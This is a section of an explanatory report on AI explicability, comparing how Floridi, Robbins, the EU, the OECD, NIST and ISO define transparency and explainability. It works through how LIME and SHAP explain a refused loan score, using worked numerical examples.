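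The defence shows that explicability can be a principle in one respectable sense of the word, but it doesn't identify any explanation that the defenders would insist on and the critics would refuse. The dispute could, however, affect how tools are counted. Because explicability had its own row in the grid, Morley and colleagues could group explanation software there and see how much of it there was. Without that row, a program that explains a model's outputs to help people find discrimination might have gone under justice.

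Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. This view seems to fit the examples better than either extreme. The city would have some reason to make its traffic program understandable, but a large enough improvement in traffic could outweigh that reason.

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medical decision support and found no clear agreement. Floridi seems not to have changed his mind. A symposium on Syndicate, a website for discussing academic books, describes his later work as still listing explicability alongside the four principles from bioethics.

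### Robbins's objections

Robbins objects to requiring AI to explain its decisions, though he thinks AI that can do so could be useful to doctors and chess players, among others. He uses "explicability" to mean the ability to explain a decision, so his arguments are about the intelligibility half of Floridi and Cowls's principle and have little bearing on accountability.

Robbins holds that the requirement is meant to keep people in control. Someone who knows which considerations led to a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. He concludes that the explanation of a loan decision is primarily for the loan officer. An applicant who learns that their debt was high relative to their income still can't judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but someone with lending experience can. Floridi and Cowls, by contrast, want customers to understand AI systems too. Cheon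 argues that explicability serves both groups, by giving the people affected good grounds for trust and decision-makers more autonomy.

The explanation also has to be of the right kind. Robbins gives the example of his daughter hitting her brother. A parent wants to know why she did it, so saying that he took her favourite stuffed animal is a better answer than "I raised my right arm", which only explains how. Similarly, a loan officer needs to know which features of an application mattered. It wouldn't help to hear that the application resembled earlier ones the lender had labelled high-risk.

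#### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins thinks the duty to explain depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. In his example, his daughter should explain why she hit her brother but need not explain why she suddenly started to dance, and it would be absurd to require all children to be "explicable". American credit law fits this view, since a lender must give an applicant reasons for a refusal whether a person or a neural network made the decision.

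Floridi and colleagues had limited their 2018 recommendation to "socially significant decisions", which seems to answer Robbins's objection. Robbins replies that once someone has specified which decisions need explanations, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. He may be right about who is owed an explanation, but a principle about AI is still useful. A bank can ask its loan officer for reasons after a decision. If it is considering a complex model, it has to plan for explanations in advance, either by choosing a model people can understand instead or by finding a reliable way to explain the complex one.

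Critics of explicability sometimes add that human decisions are opaque too. Psychologists have found that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. One answer is that human decisions have a social background that others can examine. A loan officer who acts on a hunch has also been trained, works under a lending policy and has absorbed the profession's norms. That background may explain why officers usually refuse certain applications, but it's less useful for explaining why a particular officer refused a particular application.

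#### Uses with little risk

Robbins argues that a strict requirement would also rule out useful systems. He describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identified cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks the program can't cause harm, because if it misses a case the caller is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

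If so, the program isn't harmless, but an explanation might not be the best protection. The emergency service could detect overreliance more directly by comparing how operators perform with and without the program.

Robbins makes a related point about software that checks moles for cancer. One such program worked less well on dark skin, although it wasn't using skin colour as a reason for its diagnoses. He says an explanation of the program's decisions would not reveal this fault, because the fault lies in how well the program performs. Test results for different groups of patients would reveal it, and publishing those is a matter of transparency.

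#### The catch

Robbins also sees a problem with using explainable machine learning for decisions that do need explaining. A lender might spend millions on a system that can explain its decisions. If the system refuses an applicant for being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, a human reviewer rejects the decision. If it approves an applicant for having little debt compared with their savings and a high income compared with their rent, the reviewer agrees. The reviewer must already know which considerations are acceptable, so Robbins argues that the lender could have written them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

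This argument moves too quickly from knowing which considerations are acceptable to knowing how to use them. A lender may be sure that income and debt are fair grounds for a decision and still need machine learning to work out how much each should count. Recognising a bad reason is also easier than listing all the good ones. A reviewer can reject height as a reason to refuse a loan without having thought about it before.

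Explanations could be useful even if the lender allowed only approved inputs. They might show that the model lowers some people's scores as their income rises, or that it combines innocent-looking facts into a substitute for race.

Robbins accepts that explanations can draw attention to considerations nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic program relied on eye colour, researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease. If it did, they could write it into a conventional program and no longer need machine learning to make the diagnosis. That would work for a single fact, but a pattern involving hundreds of interacting inputs would be about as hard to understand when written as rules.

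The catch is most persuasive where simple rules do nearly as well as a complex model, as in the FICO data that Davis and colleagues studied. Such a lender could reasonably write down the rules and avoid the problem. Robbins also acknowledges that applicants may want an explanation to contest a mistake or learn what to change. The catch doesn't apply to those purposes, because neither requires a reviewer to have a complete list of acceptable reasons.

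Buijsman (2026) opposes Robbins's view that some decisions don't need explanations, as the title *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* suggests.

### What each half requires in the loan case

Suppose the applicant with the score of 0.20 asks the lender for everything the principle of explicability entitles them to. The lender could answer "how does it work?" by saying that it trained the model on past loans and that the model uses income, debt and payment history. Floridi and Cowls don't say whether such a general answer would be enough.

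Floridi and colleagues set a higher standard in their 2018 paper. They wanted individuals to be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially after unwanted consequences. Even this wording refers to the process, not the particular decision. On a strict reading, intelligibility would require the lender to tell the applicant that low income and high debt did most to lower this score, and this explanation would have to be faithful to the model.

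Accountability requires the lender to identify who answers for the model, even if it bought the model from a vendor. There should also be a way to put mistakes right. Floridi and colleagues suggested an AI ombudsperson, a guided process for making complaints, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI.

A lender could do well on one half of the principle and badly on the other. It might give an applicant an accurate list of reasons, from which they discover that the lender has recorded somebody else's debt as theirs, but have no one with the authority to correct the record and score the application again. Another lender might have a named executive, a complaints office and generous compensation, but no way to find out why the model produced 0.20, so the executive would not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

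Joining the two questions in one principle makes it easier for an organisation to answer one and take credit for both. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group accepted that explaining an output isn't always possible, and said that other "explicability measures" may then be necessary, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. These are sensible precautions, but under this wording a lender could cite its records and audits as evidence of explicability without giving the applicant reasons for its decision.

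Explicability can also lose part of its accountability half, as it did when Morley and colleagues turned the five principles into requirements for developers and put auditability and redress under justice instead. So the "overreliance" on explicability they later reported was mostly about ways of understanding systems, and is weak evidence of whether there were enough tools for holding anyone responsible.

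A lender could sometimes offer evidence that its system is trustworthy while disclosing and explaining little. Floridi and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs for cases where disclosure would be too dangerous, such as those involving national security. These are a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender might use one to prove that it applied the same model to every applicant. A court could find that valuable, but the proof wouldn't tell an applicant why the model gave them a low score.

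One remedy is to separate the parts again. In 2020 Michele Loi and colleagues proposed making control, transparency and accountability each a principle in its own right. *Beyond the black box* (Solaimani and Long, 2025), written for banks and other financial firms, divides explicability into transparency, interpretability and accountability. It also offers a maturity model, a scale for judging how far an organisation has progressed. Solaimani and Long advise firms to improve step by step but to treat the three dimensions as a whole. A lender that checked itself on each dimension would be less likely to overlook a missing explanation just because its records were in good order. Solaimani and Long tested the framework by interviewing experts, so it is not yet known whether it would help refused applicants understand more.

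## Rival definitions of transparency and explainability

Floridi and Cowls chose a new word, explicability, so they never had to decide how transparency relates to explainability. Governments and standards bodies mostly kept the older words and disagree about how the two relate. In the European Union's documents, explainability is part of transparency. The OECD and the British government put both into a single principle. American and international standards bodies treat them as different properties.

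Researchers have no clear consensus on what the terms mean either, and sometimes use them interchangeably, according to *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Explainability as a part of transparency

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One was transparency, which the group divided into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

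The EU repeated this scheme in the AI Act, its main law on AI, adopted in 2024. Recital 27 defines transparency as developing and using AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.) Transparency also includes telling deployers, the organisations that use a system, what it can and can't do, and telling affected people about their rights.

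By this definition, a lender is being transparent when it explains the score of 0.20, and also when it sends every applicant a leaflet about their rights. Explainability tools are a subset of transparency tools, most of which do not explain outputs.

The EU also expects transparency to lead to understanding. The EU AI Act's *Recital 72* calls for designing high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work, and one of the Act's articles, which CERRE quotes, requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A company that sold a bank a complex credit model could hand over every weight and still fall short, because the bank couldn't make sense of them.

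The European definition is demanding because it depends on what people can do with the information. Its weakness, as with explicability, is that one word covers several achievements, so a company can take credit for transparency by keeping good records without explaining any outputs. The word "appropriate" also leaves room to argue about how much the company should have explained.

Engineers may also take "transparency" to mean something else. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared explainable-AI research with the AI Act, then still a proposal, and found that the two differed fundamentally on what transparency and explainability are. They wanted the two sides to align their definitions so that engineers could turn the rules into suitable technical practice. For example, a research survey that CERRE cites calls a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". By this definition,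 a short decision tree is transparent even if the bank keeps it secret.

### One principle with two names

Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation last revised in May 2024, has the heading "Transparency and explainability". The word "explainability" doesn't appear again in the text of the principle. The OECD asks those who develop or use AI to commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure" and to provide information for four purposes:

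- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations
- to make people aware when they are interacting with one
- to enable those affected to understand an output, through plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic that led to it
- to enable those adversely affected to challenge an output

Helping people understand an output is effectively explainability, and it is the only one of the four purposes that the OECD qualifies with "where feasible and useful". A lender could therefore describe its model's limits, tell applicants that a computer scored them, and claim that explaining a complex model isn't feasible. The last purpose, enabling people to challenge an output, has no such qualification. The lender might have more trouble meeting it, because an applicant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal has little to challenge.

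The OECD thus joins the two ideas in the heading but asks for one more strongly than the other. It gives no rule for telling them apart, although it needs one for its catalogue of tools, where "transparency" and "explainability" are separate labels. The catalogue's page has "transparent" and "explainable" as separate items in one list, but "transparency and explainability" as a single issue in another.

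The 2024 revision also moved traceability to the principle of accountability. The OECD now treats a version log as supporting accountability, while the EU treats it as supporting transparency.

Morley and colleagues encountered this kind of mismatch in 2019, when they compared five sets of AI principles in a table. They had to match explicability with two OECD principles, "Transparency and explainability" and "Accountability". They meant the table to illustrate an emerging consensus but called that consensus "fragile", partly because the documents used slightly different terms, which might not have had the same meanings.

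The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave regulators a single principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" but defined the two terms separately. Transparency is communicating suitable information about a system to the relevant people, such as when and why an organisation uses it. Explainability is how far those people can access, interpret and understand the way the system makes decisions. These definitions are close to the ones used in this report. A regulator using them could find that the lender in the loan case had met one half of the principle but not the other.

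### Different properties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the terms most sharply. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, adds interpretability as a third property and calls the three "distinct characteristics that support each other". Transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

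Applied to the refused loan, the answers might be:

- What happened: version 12 of the model gave this application a score of 0.20, using the income and debt on file, and the lender refused the loan.
- How: low income and high debt both lowered the score, income a little more than debt.
- Why: the applicant owes a lot for someone with that income, and in the lender's past data such borrowers often failed to repay.

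In this report, explainability covers both "how" and "why". A loan officer would probably struggle to sort real explanations into NIST's two categories, because a good answer to "why was I refused?" usually includes some of the "how".

The boundary between explainability and transparency is also less firm than the three questions suggest. To manage the risks of poor explainability, NIST recommends describing how an AI system functions in terms that suit the user's role and skill. A lender could do that by giving everyone the same well-written page, which looks like disclosure. Under transparency, NIST recommends support for attributing a system's decisions to subsets of its training data. A tool that did this for the 0.20 might show that the model relied heavily on a few hundred past loans to people in seasonal work, and most people would call that an explanation.

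The wording of the three definitions may change. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and asked the public for comments, so people who find the definitions unclear can propose better ones. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House also told the institute in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but these instructions don't concern the definitions.

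ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, cover transparency and explainability in separate documents. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that different people need for an AI system to be transparent to them. TS 6254, a specification published in September 2025, covers explainability and interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It treats explanation as something developers build, with steps for designing, evaluating and deploying an "explainability component". The properties of an explanation include its depth, its completeness and the expertise of its audience. Possible audiences range from developers and auditors to the "AI subject", who in the loan case is the applicant.

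The specification also lists transparency among the technical constraints on explanation methods. Presumably this refers to how much access to the model a method needs. Some methods require only the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs, while others require its weights. In this sense, the person producing the explanation needs transparency, but the person receiving it may not.

ISO/IEC also count error analysis, the study of where a model goes wrong, among the approaches to explainability. Figures showing which applicants a model misjudges would count as disclosure under most other definitions, because they describe results without explaining how the model reached them. The specification costs 204 Swiss francs, so a programmer choosing a label for a free software project has probably not read it.

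The table applies four of these schemes to three things a lender might provide. CERRE's own scheme divides interpretability into a broad sense, understanding how a system works in general, and a narrow sense, understanding why it produced a particular output.

| Scheme | Log of model versions | General account of how the model works | Reasons for one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group and Recital 27 | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
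| OECD since 2024 | Accountability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| NIST (2023) | Transparency | Explainability | Mostly interpretability |
| CERRE | Transparency | Transparency, or interpretability in the broad sense | Interpretability in the narrow sense |

The definitions disagree most in the middle column. NIST uses "explainability" for the account of a system's mechanisms, which CERRE expressly classes as transparency. Both organisations treat the reasons for a particular refusal as separate from that account. A tool that explains single outputs is therefore fairly easy to classify, but one that describes a model's general behaviour could fall under either heading.

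### Three academic distinctions

Computer scientists and philosophers have split transparency itself into parts. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own.
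- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the procedure that trained the model, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single answer.

The two-input loan formula has all three. A logistic regression with hundreds of meaningful inputs is decomposable but not simulatable. A deep neural network has none of the three to any useful degree.

Lipton contrasted transparency with post-hoc explanation, which can provide useful information without revealing how a model works. He observed that people explain their decisions in this way too. A loan officer can give reasons for a decision even though nobody, including the officer, can inspect the brain processes that led to it. The comparison supports treating explanation as separate from transparency, but it also gives some reason for worry, since people's accounts of their own decisions are often wrong.

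Lipton's transparency is close to what other writers call interpretability and has little to do with disclosure. His term "algorithmic transparency" is especially easy to misread because CERRE uses the same phrase for disclosing a model's parameters. CERRE warns readers not to confuse this disclosure with "transparent models", which people can understand directly.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in complex computer programs. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

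Suppose the lender's software read the applicant's yearly debt payments as monthly ones. The algorithm is sound, and its published description is accurate. An explanation method might correctly show that high debt lowered the score, because the model received a high figure for debt. Only a record of that run, including its input data, would reveal the mistake. Most discussions of explainability leave out this knowledge of individual runs, though it may be what a wronged applicant needs most.

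Lipton and Creel were mainly concerned with what an expert could know. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, questioned whether seeing inside a system helps people hold anyone to account. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they criticised the assumption that seeing a system lets people understand and control it. People may lack the skill to interpret what they see, or the power to act on it. An organisation can also hide something important by disclosing so much that nobody finds it. And an AI system includes the people and institutions around it, which nobody can fully understand from the code alone. An applicant who read every line of the lender's software wouldn't learn why managers decided to refuse everyone below a certain score.

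Some legal scholars make the opposite complaint, that explanation has displaced openness. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object to how research on AI and its regulation has recast the need for transparency, and they connect this to secrecy in the AI Act. If "transparency" comes to mean "explaining outputs", an organisation can give explanations, keep everything else secret and still call itself transparent.

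In her doctoral thesis, the legal scholar Kasia Söderlund describes AI transparency as a "floating signifier", a term that different groups can define to suit themselves. She also treats it as an ideal and as a practical tool of governance, and she distinguishes transparency toward individuals from transparency toward oversight bodies.

### Four lenders

If transparency and explainability are different properties, it should be possible to have either without the other. Four imaginary lenders that all refuse the same applicant provide a test.

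The first, Open Weights Bank, publishes its full neural network, the code and a description of the training data, but its letter to the applicant contains only a refusal. Closed Book Bank keeps its model secret, but its letter correctly states that low income lowered the score most, followed by high debt. Scorecard Bank publishes a simple points system. Silent Bank keeps its model secret and sends only a refusal.

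| Lender | Information about the system | Account of this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Open Weights Bank | Almost everything | None |
| Closed Book Bank | Almost nothing | Correct main reasons |
| Scorecard Bank | Everything needed to compute the score | Anyone can work it out |
| Silent Bank | Almost nothing | None |

Scorecard Bank could build its system by multiplying the numbers in the two-input formula by 100. Each applicant starts with 85 points. The bank adds 124 points for each step of income above average and subtracts 124 for each step below. For debt, it subtracts 100 points for each step above average and adds 100 for each step below. It lends to anyone who ends with zero or more, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.50. The applicant, one step below average on income and one above on debt, gets 85 − 124 − 100 = −139 points. They can see that their income lost them more points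 than their debt, and that they would pass if their debt fell by 1.39 steps or their income rose by about 1.12.

Publishing this system also explains it, which is partly why people confuse disclosure with explanation. Lenders once used scorecards of roughly this kind. Releasing a model this simple is almost the same as explaining it, but the two differ once a model is too complex to read.

Open Weights Bank and Closed Book Bank suggest that a system can be transparent without being explainable, and the reverse, but each case has a complication. Open Weights Bank has published its network, so a skilled volunteer could download it, enter the applicant's details and see how the score changes when the debt changes. The refusal is therefore at least partly explainable to that volunteer, but not to an applicant without technical help. Whether a system is explainable depends on who is asking and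 what tools they have.

Closed Book Bank isn't completely secretive, because its letter reveals something about the model, and NIST's definition of transparency includes information about a system's outputs. Every explanation discloses a little about a system, but an organization can disclose any amount of information without explaining anything.

Detailed explanations can reveal the model itself. Suppose Closed Book Bank keeps its use of the two-input formula secret but tells applicants their exact scores. An applicant with a score of 0.20 can undo the formula's final step by taking the natural logarithm of 0.20/0.80, which gives z = −1.39. That is one equation in three unknowns, b₀, b₁ and b₂. Three applicants who pool their scores, incomes and debts have three equations and can solve for the model, unless their incomes and debts fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.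 A complex model would take far more applicants. Still, a company with a valuable model has some reason to keep its explanations vague. A draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 includes security and privacy among the concerns about explanations.

By this test, transparency and explainability are distinct but related. Silent Bank and Scorecard Bank add little support for that conclusion, because a definition that merged the two properties would fit both cases. The merged definition would not be useful for describing the other two banks, which fail their customers in different ways. Open Weights Bank needs an explanation method and someone to write clearer letters, while Closed Book Bank may need an auditor.

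### Whether anyone can check reasons from a secret model

The description of Closed Book Bank assumes that its reasons are correct, but the applicant can't know that. A bank that made up its reasons, or used an unreliable explanation method, could send an identical letter. A critic could therefore argue that without transparency, the applicant can only take the bank's word for its explanation, and that the EU was right to treat explainability as part of transparency.

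The critic is right about the evidence. The draft of TS 6254 has one group of concerns about "excessive persuasion" by explanations and another about people's own biases, such as reading too much into an explanation, and a convincing letter does little to protect against any of them.

But a reason can be true before anyone has checked it. Closed Book Bank's letter is correct because of what the model computed. Publishing the model would not make the letter more correct, but it could change how confident other people can justifiably be in it. That is a good reason to want both transparency and explainability, but not a good reason to define them as the same thing.

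Checking an explanation doesn't always require publishing the model, either. Suppose a dishonest bank uses the two-input formula and gives high debt as the main reason for a refusal. An auditor who can run the model but can't see its weights enters the application again with average income and gets a score of 0.46. With the original income and average debt, the score is 0.40. Changing the income helps more, so the bank's stated reason is wrong. The same two queries would work on a neural network, although the results can be harder to interpret if its inputs interact.

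An official body could have this kind of access while the model stayed secret from competitors and the public. Lawyers call such arrangements qualified transparency, and Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, examines the form they take for oversight bodies under the AI Act. In her thesis, she argues that transparency toward individuals remains relevant but that the effectiveness of transparency toward overseers is crucial. For the applicant, that would mean relying on a regulator who has tested the bank's letters, much as people rely on food inspectors. This works only if the regulator has enough staff and is willing to do the testing.

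Applicants can partly check an explanation themselves if it makes a prediction. If a bank says "We would have approved you if your debt had been 15% lower", the applicant can pay off that amount and apply again. An explanation such as "high debt" is almost impossible to test from outside. If the bank refuses again, either the statement was false or something else has changed, such as the applicant's income or the model. To rule out a change of model, the applicant would need a modest amount of disclosure from the bank, such as a version log.

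Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can check an explanation of its decisions. Open Weights Bank could blame the applicant's debt in its letter. If that reason were false, the published network would contain everything needed to refute it, but a person couldn't discover this by reading the numbers. The volunteer would have to run experiments on the model or use an explanation method, and would also need some assurance that the published network was the one that scored the application. The relevant kind of transparency here is Creel's run transparency, which open weights alone don't provide.

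Transparency and explainability depend on each other. People need some access to a system to check explanations of it, and if the model is complex, they need explanation methods to understand what they have access to. Defining one as part of the other, as the EU does, accounts for only one direction of this dependence.

### Which definition to use

The European definition suits broad obligations. A legislator who wants companies to keep records, inform users and explain outputs can use one word for all three and leave the details to later rules. The OECD's looser pairing probably made it easier for dozens of governments to agree. Neither is much use for finding gaps in the supply of tools, because grouping different kinds of tools together can hide a shortage of one kind when another is plentiful.

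For that purpose, the simplest question is whether a tool gives people facts about the system, an understandable account of its outputs, or both. NIST's three questions are useful when an organisation assigns work, since different staff will often have to answer "what happened" and "why". Lipton's and Creel's finer distinctions are more helpful to engineers and auditors, who must decide what kind of access to request.

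The confusion can be expensive when people buy AI. A bank that asks vendors for a "transparent" credit model might get a neural network with public weights that its loan officers can't read, or a secret decision tree that they can read but aren't allowed to show to anyone. Both vendors could claim they met the request. The bank would do better to specify who has to understand what, for instance that a loan officer must be able to see the main reasons for each score and an outside auditor must be able to run the model.

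"Interpretable" can mislead in a similar way. NIST uses "interpretability" to refer to what an output means to the person using it, while Rudin and many other computer scientists call a model "interpretable" if people can understand it directly. Someone who learned the word from NIST might consider a black box with a helpful post-hoc explanation interpretable, but Rudin warns against that combination.

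Organisations can also mistake completed documentation for an explanation. CERRE recommends model cards as a basis for the instructions that the AI Act requires providers to give deployers, and thinks a complete card could cover a system's purpose, accuracy, technical characteristics and data. It is less sure about information that would help deployers interpret outputs, which it says a card might provide "possibly to some degree".

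## Why a single decision of a complex model is hard to explain

Papademas and colleagues suggested that explainability tools might be rare because complex models are hard to explain in terms people can understand. The lender in the loan case can run its model as often as it likes to investigate why one applicant got 0.20, but it has to reduce a calculation with thousands of interacting parts to two or three reasons. Researchers have invented many ways to do this, but the results often conflict, and there is usually no list of correct reasons to check them against.

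### Fitting a simple model near the applicant

A smooth curve looks almost straight to anyone who zooms in far enough. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), applies this idea to models. The lender's model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole, but its behaviour around one application might be close to a straight line, and people can read those. The method has five steps:

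1. Make thousands of variants of the application by changing facts such as income and debt at random.
2. Run the lender's model on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, so that the ones most like the real application count most.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a linear one with a handful of inputs.
5. Present the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

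In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g, out of a set G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of inputs. L measures how badly g imitates f near the application:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the variants z. D(x, z) is the distance between a variant and the real application x, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02.

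LIME needs no access to the inside of a model, so it works on almost any model. In 2016 it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees. It can also find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group, so the program had learned a quirk of the data that would be useless elsewhere.

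The explanation depends on σ, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.60 to people whose debt payments take less than 40% of their income and 0.20 to everyone else, and an applicant is at 45%. With a small σ, nearly all the weight goes to variants that also score 0.20, so the fitted line is flat and debt appears not to matter. With a large σ, the variants below 40% count too, so the line slopes steeply and debt looks decisive. Each line is a reasonable description of the model over its own range.

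Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model and reporting the result to the user. They also considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Because the sampling is random, an applicant who asked twice might get two different lists of reasons.

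### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP instead compares this applicant's score of 0.20 with the average of 0.70 and estimates how much of the 0.50 gap is due to income and how much to debt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed.

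The lender first needs to know what its model would do with only some of the facts. A model can't usually run with a blank where the debt should be, so the lender fills the blank with the debts of other people, one after another, and averages the scores. The people whose figures it borrows are the reference group. Suppose the lender's complex model gives these results:

| Facts taken from the application | Reference group: all applicants | Reference group: approved applicants |
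|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is how many there are.
- S is a group of inputs that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S come from the application and the rest come from the reference group.
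- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore the change in the score when the lender adds input i to the group.
- The fraction with factorials is a weight. If the lender added the inputs one at a time in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the inputs in S would come before i.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so each weight is 1/2. With all applicants as the reference group, adding income first lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50. Adding it after debt lowers the score by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. Income's contribution is the average, −0.30. Debt lowers the score by 0.10 when added first and by 0.30 when added after income, so its contribution is −0.20. Together, the two contributions account for the whole gap of 0.50.

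Low income alone takes 0.20 off the score, and high debt alone takes off 0.10. Another 0.20 comes off only because the applicant has both. Shapley values split this part equally between the two inputs, which seems fair, but an applicant who reads "income −0.30, debt −0.20" can't tell that the combination caused much of the drop. The lender could easily explain this when there are only two inputs, but 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

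Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three desirable properties. The attributions and the starting value of 0.70 add up to the model's output. An absent input gets an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings violate the first or third property.

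#### The choice of reference group

This proof applies only after someone has chosen a reference group, so it does not by itself settle which explanation is right. If the reference group is the approved applicants instead, income lowers the score by 0.20 or 0.30 depending on the order, which averages to −0.25. Debt lowers it by 0.40 or 0.50, which averages to −0.45. The main reason for the refusal has changed from income to debt, although the model, the application and the decision are the same. A lender that ticks reasons from the CFPB's sample list would put insufficient income first in its letter under the original reference group, and excessive obligations first under the new one.

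Neither letter contains a mistake, because they answer different questions. One answers "Why did I get less than the average applicant?" and the other answers "Why did I get less than the people you lent to?" A refused applicant probably means the second, but the formula can't establish that, and a lender free to choose the reference group could pick whichever one produces the reason it prefers to give.

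The lender also has to decide how to fill in the blanks. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using what is likely given the known facts, so the debts the lender fills in should come from people with incomes like the applicant's. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and takes debts from anyone in the reference group. The lender may then run its model on a cleaner's income with a surgeon's mortgage, a combination that hardly occurs in its records, and the model's behaviour there can affect the explanation of an ordinary application.

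### The cost of an exact answer

The table needed only four scores for each reference group, but the number doubles with every extra input. Twenty inputs require scores for about a million combinations and 60 require more than 10¹⁸, with each score averaged over the reference group. Most software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of combinations.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed that exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently for linear regression and decision trees, but that computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and a common type of neural network. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for #P-hard problems and don't expect to find one.

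Logistic regression is surprising to find on the hard list, since lenders have long relied on it as a readable method. It is hard to explain because its last step turns the sum z into a score. Explaining z instead of the score is trivial. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear formula with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the input's difference from its average. For the two-input formula in the first part of this report, that gives −1.24 for income and −1.00 for debt, which can be read directly off the sum. So an explanation can take a lot of computation even when the model is easy to read, depending on which number one explains.

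*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) found efficient ways to compute Shapley values for collections of decision trees that predict a number, under certain assumptions about the data. It also proved that computing them is intractable for random forests and similar models that choose a category, and for several kinds of neural network, even when the inputs are independent.

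In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless computed exact values for neural networks where this had previously been infeasible. Their program groups the combinations of inputs and calculates the highest and lowest contribution an input could make anywhere in each group. If the two are far apart, it splits the group and recalculates until they coincide, so it doesn't have to check the combinations one by one.

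The standard program for exact values, which goes through every combination, was faster than the new one up to about a million combinations but ran out of memory beyond that. The new program produced exact values for up to 2²⁵ combinations, about 33 million, in a median time of just over five minutes. On one dataset with 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to narrow the values to within 10% of the network's output. It failed to find tight limits for three datasets with fewer inputs, so the number of inputs isn't the only obstacle.

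A lender with two dozen inputs might now be able to check its estimates against exact values. That would remove one source of error, but the lender would still have to choose a reference group. For the refused applicant, the main reason changed with the reference group even though the figures were exact.

### Explanations that ignore the model

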